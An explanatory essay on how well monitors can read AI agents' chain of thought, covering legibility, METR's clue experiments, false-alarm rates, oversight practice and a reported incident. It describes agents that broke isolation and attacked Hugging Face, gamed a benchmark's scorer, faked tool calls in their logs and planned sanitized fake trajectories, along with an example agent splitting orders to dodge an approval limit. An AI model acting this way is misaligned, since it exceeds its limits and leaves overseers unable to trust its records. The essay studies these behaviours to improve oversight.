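Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given property of behaviour from the text or other signals it receives. The monitor is usually another language model, but it can be a person. Suppose the approval limit is £5,000 and the agent needs reagents worth £9,000. It writes, "Two deliveries are easier to store. £4,600 today and £4,400 tomorrow, both under £5,000, so no approval needed." If storage space had nothing to do with the decision, the reasoning is partly unfaithful. But a monitor checking for split orders would still catch the split easily, because the agent wrote down both amounts and the limit.

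Conversely, "B 2L, gated Thu → A" might be a faithful account of an order but useless to a monitor that doesn't know the shorthand. A text can also reveal one thing but leave out another. The passage about the reagents reveals the split, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the agent also favours Supplier A because a researcher likes that supplier.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides monitorability into legibility and coverage, which is roughly how much of the relevant reasoning the text includes. It provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to score both. This takes few resources, but the scores are only a proxy for monitorability. A more direct test is to have agents misbehave in a controlled setting and count how often a monitor detects it.

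### Why hard tasks may force reasoning into text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument for expecting a chain of thought to be monitorable. It argues that on sufficiently hard tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory.

At each token, information passes up through a fixed number of layers in the network. Attention lets a layer use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but what a high layer computes can reach a lower one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. This limits how many steps a model can do one after another without writing anything, so a longer sequence of steps has to pass through the text.

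Suppose a model has 80 layers and each step of a plan takes four of them. It can do 20 steps in a single pass. A plan that needs 100 steps in sequence takes at least five passes, so the model has to write down an intermediate result at least four times. The argument guarantees only that the model writes something between passes, so up to 20 steps within each pass can stay hidden.

The argument also doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues think people usually can, because pre-training on human text gives models a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary sense. But they accept that the visible reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays in the activations.

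Even when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a model may still think out loud out of habit. Models that cheated or sabotaged their tasks have written remarks such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from tasks that require written reasoning and how much from this habit. The difference matters because a model could lose the habit, or learn to suppress it, without losing any ability.

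Reading what the agent writes therefore protects the manager most against elaborate plans. To split an order, the agent only has to notice a limit and divide a number, which a capable model can probably do without writing anything. To divert money through an invented supplier for a year while keeping the accounts consistent, it would have to reason at length and probably leave itself notes between sessions. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe risks to be elaborate in this way, because they involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they consider this an open question. They also note that some dangerous actions will need little reasoning once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks.

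### A test with clues of different difficulty

If the argument is right, models should be much more open about a hint when they need written reasoning to make sense of it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose maths questions that the model had got wrong in all of ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers with no options to choose from, so guessing was impractical.
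2. They added one of 131 clues to the answer. Some were trivial, such as a line of code containing the answer. Others took work, such as a note giving the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.
3. They measured how likely the model was to work out each clue without any written reasoning. If the probability was 1 per cent or less, they classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought.
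4. If the model then answered the question correctly, they concluded that it had used the clue, and they examined its reasoning.

They counted reasoning as faithful in a relaxed sense if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. As an example, they imagine a model given the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, and later adds 7 to reach 23. The dream is a false account of where the calculation came from, but the reader can follow every step.

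In 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly failed even this relaxed test. Complex clues therefore made models show their working, but the models still did not reliably pass the stricter test of admitting that they had used the clue.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and judge whether the model had used one. o3 caught 99.3 per cent of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those without. It did almost as well on trivial clues, which models often failed to mention. This is good evidence that a monitor can work even when a model scores low on a hint test.

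The detector had an easier task than most monitors would. In every run with a clue, the question was too hard for the model, so a correct answer without a proper derivation was suspicious. The runs without a clue used questions the model could sometimes solve. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored most of them. The results held under modest attempts to prompt the models into disguising their reasoning, but prompting influences a model much less than training does.

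### How developers could lose it

Korbak and colleagues describe several ways in which choices that developers make for other reasons could make monitoring less effective. More reinforcement learning on outcomes could lead models away from plain English, and new architectures could let them reason at length in vectors. This may be one reason why OpenAI says it can monitor GPT-6 Astra less well than its previous model.

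Training directly on the chain of thought is another risk. Suppose a grader reads the purchasing agent's reasoning during training and lowers its reward whenever it mentions staying under the approval limit. The agent can avoid the penalty by no longer splitting orders, or by splitting them without mentioning the limit. If split orders still earn a reward because they arrive sooner, training will favour the second option. The manager would then lose the evidence of why the agent splits orders, while the agent would continue to split them.

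OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That removes the most direct pressure on models to make their reasoning look good, but some pressure can remain. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too. And if developers use a monitor to find and fix the training tasks on which models openly cheat, the cheating that remains will be the kind the monitor misses.

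Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure chain-of-thought monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding what to release. If monitorability dropped late in training, for example, a developer could release an earlier version of the model. They don't want developers to promise never to train on the chain of thought, because some such training might make models reason more safely. Showing the reasoning to every user would let more people spot problems, but could also pressure developers to make it look respectable.

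### Rare harms and false alarms

A monitor can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 |

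The probability that a flagged action is harmful is

P(harmful | flagged) = 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.009

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the monitor had the same detection and false-alarm rates as METR's clue detector, the company would catch 99 of the 100 harmful actions but also get about 38,000 false alarms. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of harmful actions could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 11,000 if half its alarms are to be real.

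A second monitor with the same rates could check every action the first one flagged. If the two made independent mistakes, 81 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones would remain, so 45 per cent of the alarms would be real. But two language models that read the same chain of thought probably make many of the same mistakes. A second check that uses different evidence should do better. To catch split orders, a short script could total the laboratory's orders from each supplier that week without reading the agent's reasoning.

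How much false alarms matter also depends on how the alarms are handled. Reviewing each of the 10,089 alarms for five minutes would take a person about 840 hours. If the program instead discarded each flagged action and had the agent try again, the same alarms might matter very little. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues argue that a monitor's accuracy doesn't by itself show whether it will prevent harm. They also point out that most of the danger may come from an attacker or a misaligned agent trying to avoid detection. The monitor would have to catch 90 per cent of those cases too, and one that catches careless cheating may do much worse against a model that has learned to conceal it.

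### Predicting behaviour from a record

To predict what the agent will do next, the manager needs to know every reason that could change its choice, but doesn't need an accurate account of the model's internal computation.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes judging a record by this standard. An agent might report, "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version." That could be a true account or a gloss to discourage questions, and a reviewer can't tell which from the sentence alone. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to something the team had removed, the reviewer can check that claim and infer the conditions under which the agent would have chosen differently. Lumbroso argues that the record should state such a condition for every important choice, in a form that a third party can test.

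The proposed record contains the options, the recommendation, the reason, the level of confidence, and what would reverse the choice. The purchasing agent might write that the options were A and B, that it recommends A because B's last two deliveries were late and the experiment is on Thursday, that it is fairly confident, and that it would choose B if the order had no deadline.

To test such a record, a person or model that took no part in the decision first reads only the record and predicts what the agent would do if the task were changed. Then someone runs the same version of the agent's model without the record, once on the original task and once on the changed one. The table applies Lumbroso's four possible results to the choice of supplier.

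| | The agent switches to B | The agent stays with A |
|---|---|---|
| The reader predicted a switch | The prediction was right | The stated condition may be decorative, or the model may have been right to ignore it |
| The reader predicted no switch | The record may omit a reason, or the model may be unstable | The prediction was right |

A sensible manager would try removing the deadline and, separately, the researcher's praise for A. According to the record, the agent should switch to B in the first case but not the second. If it switches when the praise is removed, the record probably left out a reason. A model that wrote a plausible record just to win approval would have trouble passing this test, because it couldn't predict which change the manager would try. The manager still has to think of the right change, though. A single unexpected switch could also be chance, so each version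 needs several runs.

Lumbroso has not run the test on real records, so its value is unproven. An early audit of the records was discouraging. It covered ten statements meant to specify what would reverse a decision, and all ten gave the consequences of being wrong instead. A reader cannot base a prediction on a statement like "If this is wrong, we lose a week."

The paper's main example of decisions without such records involves human judges. In Virginia, judges received a risk score for some offenders and a recommendation that they could follow or ignore without giving a reason. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than they gave white defendants with the same score. Researchers could see the pattern only across many cases, and judges did not have to record why they chose a particular sentence. Lumbroso adds that requiring reasons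 might not have reduced the gap, since people can invent reasons after the fact.

### Correcting a belief

A correction works if it changes what the agent does, even if the agent's explanations are unfaithful or hard to follow. Causal use is the easiest of the properties to check, because the manager only has to edit a line, rerun the order and see whether the agent acts differently.

Programmers who direct coding agents already depend on written instructions affecting what the agents do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, three Microsoft researchers, interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). One developer described a file of basic instructions for the agent as "the most important asset" and said he was constantly improving it. Another said the agent sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off on a tangent. Several felt they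 had little control over how an agent worked. Their remarks fit the experiments on agent memory, in which specific notes often changed what agents did while general advice often had little effect.

### Reconstructing an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a particular vulnerability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning.

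The reasoning explained behaviour that would have been puzzling from the actions alone. To prove that it had broken in, an agent had to submit a piece of data called a flag. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without breaking in, yet for days they kept looking for more ways to cheat. The transcripts show that they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI used no such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how this imagined scorer worked.

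This case is strong evidence that written beliefs help explain what agents do, since one false belief accounts for much of these agents' behavior. But correcting a false belief does not necessarily make an agent safer. An agent that learned the truth about the scorer could have submitted its flag and cheated successfully on the first day.

The agents were also remarkably open in their reasoning. One wrote that they could create a log themselves "with sanitized fake trajectory". At least a fifth of them expressed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, but they seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning. One wondered whether anyone logged its thoughts. METR suggests that OpenAI's practice of keeping chains of thought out of training may have taught models not to worry about who reads them, though it isn't sure. A monitor could have found plenty in this reasoning,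 but METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, so its report doesn't show whether anyone reading it could have stopped the attack in time.

#### Gaps and forgeries

An investigator needs a complete record, and even this unusually rich one had gaps. METR picked 100 messages at random and searched its transcripts for the action that had sent each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, partly because the agents' containers (the closed environments they ran in) sometimes reset. The agents had also communicated in places that the main collection of messages did not cover.

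About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had faked. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST", because a hidden process had substituted another command. All the faked calls that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it can't rule out more skilful forgeries, which would have been harder to find.

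An agent's ability to alter its own log is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check the agent's account against that log. If a purchasing agent could change the record of its orders, for example, its manager would need the supplier's invoices or the bank's statements, which the agent can't edit.

#### Making sense of the record

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. METR had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, such as leaving out a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one of the studied agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious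 code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

Another reason for caution was that about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR used to investigate it. METR saw no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

The wording of the messages also made them hard to understand. An agent called itself "poisoned" if it had seen a flag it wasn't supposed to have, because it expected the scorer to disqualify it. A reader who took the word literally might have suspected a cyberattack on the agent. METR's investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

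Even a complete and readable record might not have shown which of the stated reasons drove the agents. Testing that would require changing the instructions or messages and rerunning the agents, but about 95 per cent of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had shut down after the incident, and METR could not query it. The record also contains little about how the behaviour arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, which could take weeks or months and would require much deeper access.

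Outsiders also depend on the developer for what they can read. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 extracts of raw reasoning, so METR's report paraphrases the others. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Most supervisors have much less time than METR's investigators, and many don't read the reasoning at all. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers put a lot of effort into writing instructions, agreeing on a plan with the agent, and reviewing the results. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Those who did mostly skimmed it. One developer said he was glad the reasoning was there but didn't read it line by line.

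They relied on shortcuts instead. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done and checked the plan instead of the code. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. In unfamiliar areas, they tended to trust the agent, and one felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. But checking the plan instead of the code assumes that the plan is faithful, and tests of faithfulness and causal use have repeatedly cast doubt on that assumption.

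The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so it was reasonable to check the result without reading the reasoning. Doing this would be riskier with an agent that works unattended for days.

More explanation doesn't necessarily help a busy reader. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was right. The laboratory's manager could approve more bad orders after reading the agent's reasons than after seeing only the supplier and the price.

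#### Rules beforehand and inspection afterwards

Perhaps supervisors should not try to follow every action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she has to approve each reply, she might as well write the replies herself. If she looks only at overall patterns, she may notice a breach of confidence only after it has happened.

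Under one proposal, a human overseer sets rules, values and limits in advance, and specifies when the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards she reads the logs and the agent's justifications, and improves the rules. One rule for a purchasing agent might be to ask before placing a second order with the same supplier in a week.

Baum and colleagues identify four places where this can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the laboratory, the manager might forget to mention split orders, the agent might not count two halves of a purchase as two orders, it might ignore the rule, or nobody might read the log. Their account is philosophical and they do not test it. But it makes clear that written rules must affect what the agent does, and that later inspection needs a reliable record. Important limits are safer built into the ordering software, which will stop an order that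 exceeds them whatever the agent believes.

#### Checking reports against evidence

Inspection is more reliable if it starts from what the agent did rather than from the agent's own account. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for monitors that must find the decisions a user should check and point to the evidence for them.

One part of the benchmark, SilentSwap, challenges the developers' trust in tests with 500 changes to working software that alter what the software does without causing any existing test to fail. In one example, a program that should count an answer as correct only if it matches exactly now also accepts answers with a similar meaning, so its scores no longer mean the same thing. Another part uses 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor is given only what happened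 before the objection and has to find the decision the user objected to.

To help the monitor, Sun and colleagues wrote a program that collects pieces of evidence, such as lines of code, messages and tool results, and links each piece to its source. Ordinary code groups the pieces that belong to the same activity and connects related groups, and a language model then judges what the user needs to know. For the purchasing agent, the program might put the request for £9,000 of reagents next to the two orders that followed, so that the manager could see the split without reading the agent's explanation.

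In most settings, eight language models did better with this arrangement than with the original material. On SilentSwap, GLM-5.3's scores on the three measures rose from 0.510 to 0.605, from 0.678 to 0.710, and from 0.560 to 0.708. On the real sessions, no model scored above 0.61 on any measure, with or without the arrangement, so a supervisor relying on such a monitor would still miss many of the decisions that users later objected to.
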